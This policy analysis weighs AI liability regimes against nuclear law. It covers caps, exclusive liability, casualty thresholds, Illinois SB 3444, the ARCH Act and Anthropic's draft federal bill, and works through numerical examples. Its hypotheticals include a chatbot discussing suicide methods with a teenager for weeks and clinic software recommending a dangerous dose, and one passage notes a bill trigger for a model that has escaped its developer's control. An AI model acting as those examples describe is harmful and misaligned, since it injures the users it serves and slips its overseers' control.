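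In *McMunn v. Babcock & Wilcox Power Generation Group, Inc.* (2017), the Third Circuit ruled against people who blamed their cancers on emissions from a nuclear fuel plant in Apollo, Pennsylvania. The court held that Price-Anderson had displaced their ordinary negligence claims and that they did not have enough evidence to take their federal claims to trial.

The sisters Nikki Mazzocchio and Angela Kraus did better. They lived for years in apartments that flooded with water from Coldwater Creek, and doctors diagnosed both with the same blood cancer in 2018. The companies that had handled the waste argued that the sisters had to show a breach of the federal dose limits. In *Nikki Mazzocchio v. Cotter Corporation*, Arnold (2024) let them rely on Missouri's standards as well.

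The disagreement is over a clause that applies state law to these cases unless it is "inconsistent with the provisions of such section". Judge Arnold read the clause literally. The section covers insurance and liability and does not mention dose limits, so he reasoned that a stricter state standard cannot be inconsistent with it. He added that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had said in 1986 that obeying its own regulations did not protect a company from state lawsuits.

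The Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae* (2026) calls that ruling wrong. The department argues that the 1988 amendments replaced state claims with a new federal one, and that courts should borrow state law only to fill gaps, such as the deadline for suing or the effect of the victim's own carelessness. In its view, the permissible level of radiation is not a gap, because federal regulators have already set the limits. Three federal appeals courts agree with the department and one agrees with Arnold. The department still advised the Supreme Court to wait, and the Court declined to hear the case on May 18, 2026, according to Nuclear News' *Supreme Court declines to hear case involving St. Louis contamination* (2026). A company that stays within the federal limits is therefore safe from these suits in Pennsylvania, Illinois and Florida, but not in Missouri.

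| Claimant | Safety standard | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pipefitter (1994) | federal | lost |
| Researcher's widow (2017) | federal, because both sides assumed it | lost |
| Neighbours of Rocky Flats (2015) | Colorado nuisance law | claim survived |
| Coldwater Creek sisters (2024) | Missouri and federal | claim continues |

The cap played no part in any of these results.

For AI, this route could limit injured people's claims more than a cap would. Suppose Congress required developers to test chatbots for dangerous advice and made those tests the only standard of care. A developer's model passes, but six months later it spends three weeks discussing suicide methods with a teenager, in conversations much longer than any the tests covered. A jury following Missouri's approach could decide that a careful company would have tested long conversations. Under the federal approach, the family would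 recover nothing because the model had passed the required tests, no matter how high the cap was.

An inspector can compare a radiation dose limit with the reading on a worker's badge. AI safety rules so far mostly require companies to publish plans, run tests and report incidents. A company can do all this and still sell a model that gives a particular person terrible advice, so compliance with these rules is weaker evidence of care than compliance with a dose limit. The Ohio bill that would protect developers who hold a private safety certificate has the same weakness, and its protection would apply even without a catastrophe.

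### Losing the other defendants

Exclusive liability does not harm victims if the one party they can recover from is able to pay. Price-Anderson mostly ensures that the money is there by making the reactor owner's insurance and the industry pool cover whatever a supplier owes.

Suppose an AI statute made the developer exclusively liable for any injury its model caused but created no compensation fund. A clinic's software recommends a dangerous dose, a nurse notices, and the clinic's manager tells her to give it anyway. The patient's losses are $1 million. The clinic has $700,000 of insurance and the developer, a failing start-up, has $200,000. Under ordinary law, the patient could sue both and collect $900,000. Under the statute, the patient would collect $200,000, and the clinic would pay nothing even though it was most at fault.

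Recent litigation over Coldwater Creek shows how much depends on whom the fund covers. In February 2025 another federal appeals court read Price-Anderson's indemnity broadly enough to help a company that had never signed a contract with the government. K&L Gates' *Expanded Interpretation of Price Anderson Act Is Another Positive Sign for Commercial* (2025) describes the ruling as good for the industry. It could also help people with claims against such a company, because the Treasury would back the company. The government objected to that liability and asked the Supreme Court to step in. Its *Reply Brief for the Petitioner* (2026) warned that taxpayers could owe up to $16.6 billion per incident for the wrongs of private companies far removed from its own contracts.

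Lawmakers drafting an AI law with exclusive liability would face the same choice. They could have the developer's fund pay for the clinic's mistakes, which would make the fund more expensive, or let the patient sue the clinic, which would give up some of the simplicity that exclusive liability is meant to provide. Limiting exclusive liability to catastrophes would at least keep it from applying to routine patient injuries.

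### One chatbot and 120 deaths

A cap starts to matter for routine injuries when the law adds them together. Suppose that over twelve months 120 people die by suicide after separate conversations with the same chatbot. They lived in different states and never met. Each family can prove its case, each claim is worth $5 million, and the developer can pay them all. The total is:

120 × $5 million = $600 million

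If a court treats the deaths as 120 separate injuries, every family gets $5 million. The table shows what happens if the court treats the deaths as one event and divides the capped sum in proportion to each loss.

| Treatment of the deaths | Developer pays | Each family gets |
|---|---|---|
| 120 separate injuries | $600 million | $5 million |
| One event, $15 billion cap | $600 million | $5 million |
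| One event, $2 billion cap | $600 million | $5 million |
| One event, $300 million cap | $300 million | $2.5 million |
| One event with 3,000 other injuries, $2 billion cap | $2 billion | $2.8 million |

A cap as large as those in most AI proposals would not reduce these families' compensation if they were the only claimants. The last row shows the more realistic danger, which is that a broader definition of a shared cause makes more people divide the same sum. If the event also included 3,000 users who survived with injuries worth $1 million each, total losses would be $3.6 billion, and a $2 billion cap would cut every claim by 44%.

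Insurers and their customers already fight over this question, because many policies limit what the insurer pays per occurrence. *Fluor Corporation v. Zurich American Insurance Co* (Eighth Circuit, 2023) arose after people sued over injuries from lead emissions and Fluor settled with some of them for $300 million. The trial judge held that Zurich's limit was $3.5 million per occurrence and that its early payments had used it up. The appeals court reversed that ruling and sent the case back. Under a policy limit, the customer still owes the victims whatever the insurer doesn't pay, whereas a legal cap would leave the victims with any loss above the cap.

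### The hundredth death

Legislators often define a catastrophe by the number of victims, commonly 100, as the Illinois bill SB 3444 does. Suppose the $300 million cap applies once a chatbot has caused 100 deaths in twelve months.

| Deaths in twelve months | Developer pays | Each family gets |
|---|---|---|
| 99 | $495 million | $5 million |
| 100 | $300 million | $3 million |
| 120 | $300 million | $2.5 million |

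The hundredth death reduces the developer's liability by $195 million and the compensation for each of the other 99 families by $2 million. If those families had already collected their $495 million, and the statute counted those payments towards the cap, the hundredth family would get nothing. A developer with 98 proven deaths against it would also have a financial reason to argue that its product had killed two more people, because the hundredth death would bring the cap into effect.

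The cliff comes from combining a headcount with a low cap. Price-Anderson has no such cliff, since its limit has no effect until claims actually exceed $16.3 billion. An AI statute could avoid one by setting the cap at or above what victims would be owed just below the threshold:

cap ≥ threshold number of deaths × the largest likely award

With a threshold of 100 deaths and awards of up to $20 million per death, the cap would have to be at least $2 billion. Even that figure leaves out injured survivors and property damage, so a trigger based on total losses would be safer than one based on deaths.

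Families might still prefer a capped scheme if it came with strict liability. Suppose that only 40% of the 120 families, rather than all of them, could prove carelessness or a defect, but 70% could win if they had to prove only that the chatbot caused the death. Under ordinary law, a family's claim would then be worth $2 million on average. Under strict liability, 84 families would win, and even with a $300 million cap the average across all 120 would be $2.5 million.

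### The same deaths without a cap

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, published a model bill in July 2026 that adds deaths together for the opposite purpose. The *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act ("ARCH Act")* would have states declare building and releasing frontier models an abnormally dangerous activity, the same category as blasting with dynamite. The developer would be strictly liable for catastrophic harm, with no cap.

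The bill defines catastrophic harm as any of the following:

- 100 deaths
- substantial physical injury or illness to 500 people
- more than $1 billion of property damage in twelve months
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure

The deaths can come from separate events over any twelve-month period, and from several models as long as one developer made or controlled them. Deaths in March from one version of a developer's chatbot would count together with deaths in September from another. Because the period can start on any date, 60 deaths between July and December and 60 more between the following January and June would also qualify.

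All 120 families would therefore have a claim without proving carelessness or a defect. Using the same odds as before, the hundredth death would raise the developer's expected bill instead of cutting it:

99 × 40% × $5 million = $198 million

100 × 70% × $5 million = $350 million

Each family's claim would gain $1.5 million in expected value. Under the ARCH Act, adding the deaths together helps the families because meeting the threshold gives them an easier claim and takes nothing away. Under a cap, meeting the same threshold would limit the developer's liability. Families would therefore argue for combining the deaths under the ARCH Act but against it under a cap, and the developer would argue the opposite in each case.

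The bill would be difficult to apply because a family would have to show that the developer's models caused its relative's death and at least 99 others. The developer could dispute whether the conversation or something else caused each death. If it succeeded for 21 of the 120, only 99 would remain and nobody would have the strict liability claim. A family suing over the first death in January might also have to wait until December to know whether the threshold had been reached, although the bill allows six years to sue. The bill provides no method for a court to establish the count.

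Claimants who don't meet the bill's requirements could still sue on other grounds, because section 8 preserves every other claim, including negligence and product liability. The Rocky Flats neighbours had no such provision to rely on. The bill also exempts hospitals, cloud companies and ordinary users from liability under the new law but leaves their liability under existing law unchanged, so the nurse's patient could still sue the clinic.

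The companion bill, the Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, has no minimum number of victims, so it would help people injured outside a catastrophe. It would define a frontier model as a product and its developer as the manufacturer, which would settle whether a chatbot is a product or a service. A plaintiff would still have to prove a defect, but the court would have to consider whether the developer had tested the model properly, monitored it after release and given people a workable way to stop it.

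It also addresses the problem that defeated O'Conner, because obeying a regulation or an industry standard would not by itself defeat a claim. Developers would have to keep their test results, logs and incident reports for six years, and a court could presume that any records they failed to produce would have hurt their case. These rules could help a plaintiff suing over a chatbot more than strict liability would, since the company holds most of the evidence.

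A developer would reasonably complain that the two bills leave it with unlimited liability and no protection for doing what regulators asked. The bills also create no fund and require no insurance, so victims of the $500 billion catastrophe would have a strong legal claim against a bankrupt company that couldn't pay them in full. The bills work much better for the 120 deaths, where the developer can pay.

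### When a catastrophe uses up the money

A routine claimant can win in court, fall outside the cap and still go unpaid because a catastrophe has used up the developer's money. In the hospital failure, losses are $10 billion and the developer has $3 billion. Suppose another family holds an unrelated $5 million judgment against the same developer, and all claims rank equally.

| Rule | What the family collects |
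|---|---|
| No cap | $1.5 million |
| $2 billion cap, family outside the event | $5 million |
| $2 billion cap, family inside the event | $1 million |

In this case the cap helps the family, as long as the law keeps its claim separate. The hospital patients can take only $2 billion, which leaves $1 billion for everyone else the developer owes. Without a cap, the family would have to share $3 billion with 10,000 patients. The family's $3.5 million gain comes from those patients, whose losses are just as real, so this is a weak argument for caps in general. But a catastrophe cap can sometimes raise what a person with a routine injury recovers.

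When routine and catastrophic claims draw on the same pool, a disaster can use up the money for routine claims. An industry fund that helps pay everyday judgments, like the second layer of Stetler's design, might be full one day and committed to a disaster the next. A separate account for routine claims would prevent this but would leave less for the disaster.

### Protections a drafter could add

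The most useful protection against capping routine injuries is a narrow trigger, like the certified model failure that CSIS proposes, with the minimum loss set close to the size of the cap. The hospital failure would qualify because one fault led to the wrong treatment for 10,000 patients, but the 120 suicides would not unless investigators traced them to one specific fault. A narrow trigger also denies some people the scheme's benefits, as it did when those who sued over Three Mile Island could not use the waiver of defences.

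A savings clause should cover more than the right to sue. If it preserves a negligence claim but lets a federal standard define negligence, the claimant is in O'Conner's position. A better clause would keep the state's standard of care, treat compliance with the federal standard as evidence only, and leave other defendants open to suit. The ARCH Act can preserve every claim because it has no cap. A law with a cap could not preserve state claims for people injured in a catastrophe, because they could use those claims to recover damages above the cap. Its savings clause would have to apply to everyone whose injury falls outside the trigger, so the definition of the trigger would determine who keeps their state claims.

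Giving priority to bodily injury claims helps injured people when much of the loss is property damage. If a grid failure causes $1 billion of injuries and $9 billion of property damage under a $2 billion cap, equal treatment pays everyone 20 cents on the dollar. Paying the injured first gives them the full $1 billion and leaves property owners with about 11 cents on the dollar. Most people would probably accept that if the property owners were large companies, but fewer would if they were families whose houses had burned down.

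A minimum payment per victim may help injured survivors at the expense of bereaved families. In the example with 120 deaths and 3,000 injuries, suppose the law guaranteed everyone the first $500,000 of their loss within the $2 billion cap. The guarantee would use $1.56 billion, and the other $440 million would cover about a fifth of the remaining losses. Each injured survivor would get $608,000 instead of $556,000, but each bereaved family would get $1.5 million instead of $2.8 million. A minimum makes everyone better off only if somebody pays for it from outside the cap. Raising the 120 families' payments from $2.8 million to their full $5 million would cost the Treasury or the industry about $267 million.

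The last protection is to remove the cap for a developer that behaves badly enough. The Oil Pollution Act of 1990 limits what a company owes for damage from a spill, unless gross negligence, wilful misconduct or a breach of federal safety rules caused the spill. When BP's Deepwater Horizon well blew out in 2010, the limit for an offshore installation was $75 million plus the whole cost of the cleanup. BP said it would not rely on the limit, and in 2014 a federal judge found the company grossly negligent.

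Nuclear law is less consistent on wilful misconduct. According to 2002 testimony to the United States Senate, some of its indemnity arrangements restrict cover for such misconduct and others apparently do not.

Breaking the cap would restore some of the incentive to be careful, but only for a developer that could pay more than the capped sum. Insurers could accept this, since a policy can keep its own limit and leave the developer to pay the rest. But victims would have to prove gross negligence, and in BP's case a ruling took more than four years. For AI, the provision on breaching federal safety rules would have little effect until detailed federal rules existed.

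The Oil Pollution Act also contains a simpler protection. Its limit applies to cleanup, damaged property, lost income and similar losses, but not to deaths and injuries. Eleven workers died on the Deepwater Horizon, and their families' claims came under other laws. An AI statute could likewise cap property and business losses and leave bodily injury uncapped. The cap would then not limit what families like the Raines could recover, however a court counted the deaths. But insurers could still face claims from 10,000 injured patients at once, which is a large part of the exposure the cap was supposed to limit.

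## Why consumer advocates and seekers of catastrophe insurance disagree

Consumer advocates and people who want catastrophe insurance for AI mostly have different victims in mind. Consumer advocates think of families like the Raines, who have a claim today against a company that could probably pay it. Supporters of catastrophe insurance think of people hurt in a future disaster, who might have a strong claim against a company that has gone bankrupt. One law could help both groups of victims, but much of the public argument in 2026 was about whether to exempt developers from liability altogether.

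### The case for keeping the courts open

Public Citizen is an American consumer group that lobbies and brings lawsuits. On the website where it published *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit* (2026), it describes litigation as a way to remedy or deter wrongdoing and "meaningfully slow abuses of power". An injured person can sue without waiting for a regulator to act, and a state court can apply the ordinary duty of care to a product that no legislature foresaw. This matters for AI because people were asking chatbots about their medicines and suicidal thoughts before most legislatures had considered such uses.

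A fund is also insecure because a later Congress can neglect it. The vaccine fund still pays $250,000 for a death, the figure Congress chose in 1986, whereas juries can take account of rising prices and wages. Politics also tends to favour defendants. Developers know that a cap could save them money and can pay lobbyists to ask for a low one, but most of the people who would bear the cost don't yet know that they will be injured.

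The American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers, and the National Consumer Law Center, which works for low-income consumers, have opposed federal efforts to override state AI laws. Trial lawyers also have money at stake, since they commonly take a third of what a client wins.

None of these three groups appears to have taken a public position on a capped compensation pool for AI. Public Citizen has long criticised the nuclear cap as a subsidy to reactor owners, so it would probably be sceptical of one for AI. But a group can oppose preemption and immunity without opposing a pool, because a pool that left every existing claim intact would only add to the money plaintiffs could collect.

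### The case for cover that will pay

A right to full compensation is worth little if the defendant cannot pay. *Re: Anthropic's suggested SB 1047 amendments*, a post on the forum LessWrong about a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, gives the example of a developer worth $5 billion that contributes to a $400 billion catastrophe. Even if the victims won every case and took everything the company had, they would get just over a cent per dollar lost.

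People who accept this arithmetic still disagree about what to do. The post concludes that developers should pay penalties for taking dangerous risks, whether or not anybody gets hurt, as nuclear plants do for unsafe practices. Trout started from the same problem in 2024 but proposed compulsory insurance with a cap. Penalties might prevent a disaster, but if one happened anyway, they wouldn't help the victims unless the government had saved the money. Insurance would pay victims at least something.

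Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called compulsory insurance "a decent step", saying it would push insurers to work out how large the risks are (PPC Land, 2026). That argument doesn't depend on a cap, because an insurer can learn about a developer's safety whether or not the law limits what the developer owes.

Insurers have a commercial interest in caps, but that doesn't make the argument for them wrong. Somebody has to be willing to sell the policy, and victims would be no better off with a promise of unlimited cover from a company that might fail.

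### Illinois SB 3444 and the hundredth victim

State Senator Bill Cunningham, a Democrat, introduced Illinois Senate Bill 3444 in February 2026. The bill would excuse the developer of a frontier model from liability for "critical harms", defined as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion of property damage. A model would count as frontier if its training took more than 10^26 operations or cost more than $100 million in computing.

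The harm would also have to result either from someone using the model to create or use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from the model doing something, without meaningful human intervention, that would be a crime if a person did it.

The developer would keep its protection if it had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety protocol and a transparency report before releasing the model. It could redact trade secrets from both documents. It could also comply by accepting the European Union's safety rules for the most capable models, or by agreeing to let a federal agency test its models. Munis (2026), in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*, notes that the bill had no means of enforcing the safety protocol. A developer that carelessly failed to follow its own protocol might therefore still owe nothing.

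SB 3444 provided immunity from liability, with no fund, insurance or public money to replace the lost claims. Suppose criminals use a model to make a biological weapon, and each victim's losses are $5 million. A jury finds that the developer, which can afford to pay, was careless but not reckless. Under SB 3444, the developer would owe $495 million if there were 99 victims but nothing if there were 100. Under a $15 billion cap, the 100 victims would receive their full $500 million.

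The bill might also have applied to some of today's chatbot claims. Many states make it a crime to help someone commit suicide, and nobody at the company intervenes in most conversations. PPC Land's account of the definition mentions no requirement that the 100 deaths happen in one event or within one year. A developer facing 120 suicide claims could therefore argue that its chatbot had acted without human intervention in a way that would be criminal for a person, and that the families had lost their claims. A court might well reject this reading, but the families would have to litigate it. The bill could thus protect a developer from claims over scattered deaths but perhaps not from claims over a disaster like the hospital failure, where doctors and nurses could have questioned the doses.

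OpenAI supported the Illinois bill. Caitlin Niedermeyer of its Global Affairs team testified that differing state rules could create friction "without meaningfully improving safety", and a spokesperson said the approach would reduce serious risks while letting people and businesses use the technology. This position has some merit, because a company that has to satisfy fifty states will spend money on lawyers that it could spend on testing, and it cannot foresee everything a determined criminal will do with its model. But Illinois could have required the same published plans without taking away victims' claims.

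Anthropic opposed the bill. Cesar Fernandez, who runs its relations with state and local governments, called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card". Anthropic backed another Illinois bill, SB 3261, which would require developers to publish plans for public safety and child protection. It would also make them liable if a model caused a child's death, physical injury or severe emotional distress, including through self-harm. That could directly help families like the Raines, but not adults who say ChatGPT left them psychotic.

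SB 3444 does not appear to have passed, and its last reported committee deadline was April 24. Legal experts told Munis in April that it was unlikely to pass. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, said that a company's state of mind usually does not matter legally when the activity is very dangerous, and that intent would be very hard to prove in an AI case. By then Cunningham himself doubted that a final version would give developers sweeping relief. In July, Illinois enacted a different frontier AI law, SB 315, which the law firm Morrison Foerster describes as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers.

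SB 3444 has probably made caps harder to sell. The Secure AI project, an advocacy group, said it had asked people in Illinois whether AI companies should be exempt from liability, and 90% were against it. That result shows strong opposition to immunity, but little about what people think of a compensation fund with a limit. Still, a voter who has just heard about the bill may see both ideas as ways of letting AI companies off.

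### A liability shield that nobody quite asked for

The same confusion appeared in Washington. On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on the leading developers to slow down together. He asked the government for a "narrow waiver" of antitrust law so that they could discuss safety. Three days later, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee to be wary of any liability exemption for AI companies, according to *Don’t Give AI Companies What They Want, U.S. Treasury Secretary Tells Lawmakers* (Wright, 2026).

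An antitrust waiver and a liability exemption protect companies from different claims. If OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to delay their next models, a customer or the government might accuse them of running a cartel, and the waiver would protect them. It would not affect a family's claim over a suicide or a hospital's claim over a faulty model. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company did not think it needed even the waiver.

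Bessent went further on CNBC on September 21, saying that the labs had warned of a 10% chance that they would destroy the world and then asked for a "liability shield" (quoted in Pringle 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity*). The 10% was the upper end of a personal estimate by Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic. Amodei's reported September request concerned antitrust, so Bessent was wrong to treat it as a request for a liability shield. His suspicion had some basis, however, because OpenAI had supported such a shield in Illinois five months earlier.

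He said the government could not absolve the companies and take responsibility itself, and that the companies could slow down whenever they liked. An industry pool that made developers pay for one another would be consistent with that position, though he was not discussing one. A federal backstop of the kind CSIS recommends would be much harder to reconcile with it.

Hostility to antitrust waivers could also hurt proposals for a pool. Friedman's plan includes a waiver, and a mutual insurer might need one. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of requests for waivers from leading AI companies. Congress could address that concern by having an independent insurer do the inspections and keep each company's information from its competitors.

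Opposing an exemption does not give anyone a claim, either. Eastland reports that on October 9 a new federal task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told developers to disclose incidents immediately and "remedy any and all harm". That instruction did not settle how developers and users share the blame.

Some members of Congress want to settle that by making more people liable. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that several senators from both parties pressed for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models when someone misuses them. This is nearly the opposite of exclusive liability. A House Democrat has also drafted a bill to make it easier for injured people to sue developers, and on the same day the leading Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a framework for catastrophic risks (Law360's *House, Senate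 Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*). Both liability proposals could help victims win, but victims of the $400 billion disaster would still recover only about a cent on the dollar from the $5 billion developer.

### What Anthropic's draft leaves to the states

In October, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. The bill would let the Commerce Department ask a federal court to block a model that posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion of damage (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that had escaped its developer's control.

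Anthropic says its draft bill does not cap liability. Anthony Cimino, its head of federal affairs, said that the text "preserves the role of state common law on liability" and that the threshold for blocking a model does not absolve companies. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the statement in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* to attack the draft on other grounds, mainly that it gives the government too little power to stop a dangerous model.

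Common law, which judges develop case by case, includes negligence, so keeping it would protect most of the chatbot suits. But the draft would override state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reports, which can help in a negligence case. If a developer hid a dangerous failure that state law required it to report, a family could use the breach as evidence of carelessness. How much the override would weaken the family's case would depend on whether federal rules required a similar report and let plaintiffs use it.

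Cimino cited the Atomic Energy Act as an example of ordinary federal preemption. A trial lawyer would find that alarming, because federal control of nuclear safety led judges to tell O'Conner that only the federal dose limit counted. Anthropic's wording may well avoid that result, but adding an express statement that compliance with the federal rules is no defence would make it much safer for plaintiffs.

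The draft treats court orders differently from damages. According to *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026), the draft would prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. A parent whose child died could still seek damages in a California court, but an advocacy group might not be able to ask the same court to suspend the model that caused the death on the ground that it also threatened a catastrophe. After the criticism, Cimino said Anthropic would revise the preemption language and make clearer that states could regulate a developer's ability to shut a model down.

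### The same threshold with opposite effects

Several bills use similar casualty figures for quite different purposes.

| Bill | Threshold | What happens at the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| SB 3444 | 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of property damage | the developer owes nothing unless it acted intentionally or recklessly |
| SB 3261 | an incident that could kill or seriously injure 50 people | the incident reporting system applies |
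| Anthropic's draft | more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage | the government can ask a court to block the model |
| ARCH Act | 100 deaths, among other tests | the developer is strictly liable, with no cap |

Safety advocates generally want low thresholds for reporting duties and emergency powers, so that they apply to more events, while a plaintiff would want a high threshold for a cap or an immunity. Copying a definition from one kind of law into the other is therefore dangerous. Cimino said Anthropic took its threshold from California law, which is a normal way to draft a bill. If the drafters of a liability cap did the same, a figure that legislators chose to get more incidents reported could limit what 51 injured people recover.

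Supporters of catastrophe insurance can reply that a careful drafter would notice the problem. The dispute is about whether Congress would stay careful through years of amendments. Consumer advocates can point to the 1988 nuclear amendments, which Congress wrote with Three Mile Island in mind and which then governed a pipefitter's claim. Supporters can respond that the nuclear cap itself has never reduced an award. Both sides are right about Price-Anderson, so a better test for an AI bill is how much an ordinary claimant would lose if a court read the bill's trigger broadly.

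### Full payment or bankruptcy

Suppose the $400 billion catastrophe happens after Congress has capped liability at $20 billion, roughly the most Trout thinks private insurers could cover for one company. The table shows how much victims would recover for each dollar they lost, assuming they win their cases and insurers will sell the coverage.

| Developer's own resources | No cap or compulsory insurance | $20 billion cap, fully insured | $20 billion of insurance, no cap |
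|---|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | 1.25 cents | 5 cents | 6.25 cents |
| $400 billion | $1 | 5 cents | $1 |

A supporter of the cap who is thinking of the smaller developer sees victims recovering four times as much, while a consumer advocate who is thinking of the larger one sees them losing 95% of their compensation. They could agree on every number in the table and still disagree about the bill, because they are comparing it with what victims would recover from different developers without it. Developers can also move from the first row towards the second. A cap chosen for a financially fragile company could last for decades after the company became rich, as the fixed nuclear cap lasted while the reactor industry grew.

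The last column is better for victims in both cases, so supporters of the cap have to show that without it insurers would not sell the cover, or would charge more than developers could afford. Since each policy has its own limit, this will be easiest to show where one insurer also covers many of the model's users.

The cap would leave $380 billion of losses uncovered. If the Treasury paid them, it would cost about $1,100 per person in the United States. Bessent's remarks suggest that the present administration would resist promising in advance to pay. If Congress passed the cap but refused to pay, the victims would bear the loss themselves, which is the outcome consumer advocates fear most. Anyone who supports a cap because of the public money behind it should therefore want that money in the same bill.

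### Who gives up what

A trade between present claimants and future victims may look fair on average and still be hard on the people who make it. Suppose 1,000 people a year have routine claims against AI developers worth $1 million each on average. A new law sets up a $20 billion catastrophe fund and in exchange makes federal rules the only standard of care, so a fifth of these people lose cases that they would otherwise have won. The yearly cost to them is:

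20% × 1,000 × $1 million = $200 million

If the chance of a catastrophe large enough to use the whole fund is 1% a year, the average yearly benefit to its victims is:

1% × $20 billion = $200 million

The two sums are equal, but 200 people lose their compensation every year, while the fund pays nothing in most decades. Those people also have no reason to expect that they will ever benefit from the fund. Its supporters could fairly answer that the disaster's victims matter just as much, and that those victims cannot lobby for themselves because nobody knows who they will be.

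Catastrophe insurance does not require this exchange, however. The $20 billion comes from developers and insurers, not from the 200 people who lose their cases. Congress might accept the exchange to win the industry's support, so consumer advocates have good reason to ask what the industry gets in return whenever someone proposes a fund.

### Allies in both camps

Consumer advocates worry about catastrophes too. In November 2026, Public Citizen and three other groups sued five AI companies to halt development of their most advanced models. ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) describes the plaintiffs as online safety and consumer advocacy groups. Their complaint, Irreplaceable Education Fund, quotes Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25% chance that AI will go "really, really badly" and an old prediction by Sam Altman that AI would probably lead to the end of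 the world.

The suit also cites an amended filing from that week in which, by the plaintiffs' account, Anthropic said that the whole insurance industry combined might be unable to underwrite a catastrophic AI incident. Supporters of a government backstop could cite the same statement to argue that public money must back private insurance, while the plaintiffs use it to argue that the companies should stop. The suit asks for court orders instead of compensation. That fits a fear of extinction, which no fund could compensate for, but it would not help a family that wants its medical bills paid.

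Some of the people most worried about catastrophes also reject caps. The Future of Life Institute's ARCH Act would make developers strictly liable, with no cap on damages. Gabriel Weil, who helped lawmakers in New York and Rhode Island write bills to increase developers' liability, told Munis that SB 3444 was "pretty indefensible". He told Politico that covering the worst AI risks with public money, without regulation like that for reactors, would amount to giving up on reducing those risks. Yet he also contributed to the July 2026 report alongside insurers and brokers.

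The companies also disagree with each other. OpenAI supported Illinois's SB 3444 and Anthropic opposed it, and neither appears to have published a position on a capped industry pool. A consumer group can therefore infer little from Anthropic's opposition to the bill about whether the company would accept a cap of several billion dollars backed by insurance.

### Terms that both sides could accept

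Compulsory insurance could help victims recover more without a cap on damages. Suppose a frontier developer with $50 million in assets injures 100 people, whose losses total $500 million. Under ordinary law, they would recover 10% of their losses. If the developer had to carry $500 million of cover, as each reactor site does, they could recover everything. Trout expects insurers to charge 6% to 10% of the cover, so the policy would cost $30 million to $50 million a year. A small start-up could not pay that, but a company able to spend $100 million on computing for one model might.

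Consumer groups would give up nothing, as long as the insurance covered the claims people actually bring. Insurers would keep the limit on each policy, so they would not have to take on unlimited risk. Developers would be the most likely to object, along with an administration that prefers existing law to new requirements. If insurers then refused to sell at a reasonable price, developers could return to Congress and ask for a cap, much as the utilities did in the 1950s. A mutual insurer could reduce the pressure for a cap by giving developers another place to buy cover.

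An industry pool without a cap would also preserve plaintiffs' rights, as Friedman's proposal shows. Careful developers would bear most of the cost, paying for a rival's failure. They could reasonably ask for a limit on what each contributes, and Congress could grant it without limiting what the responsible company owes. For instance, a contributor might owe no more than $3 billion, while victims could still sue the company that injured them for the rest of their losses.

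A legal cap would be much harder to agree on. Supporters would have the best chance if they limited it to property and business losses and used the same law to provide public money for losses above the cap. Consumer groups might still refuse, since a later Congress could extend the cap to injuries. Insurers might find such a narrow cap too weak to be worth having.
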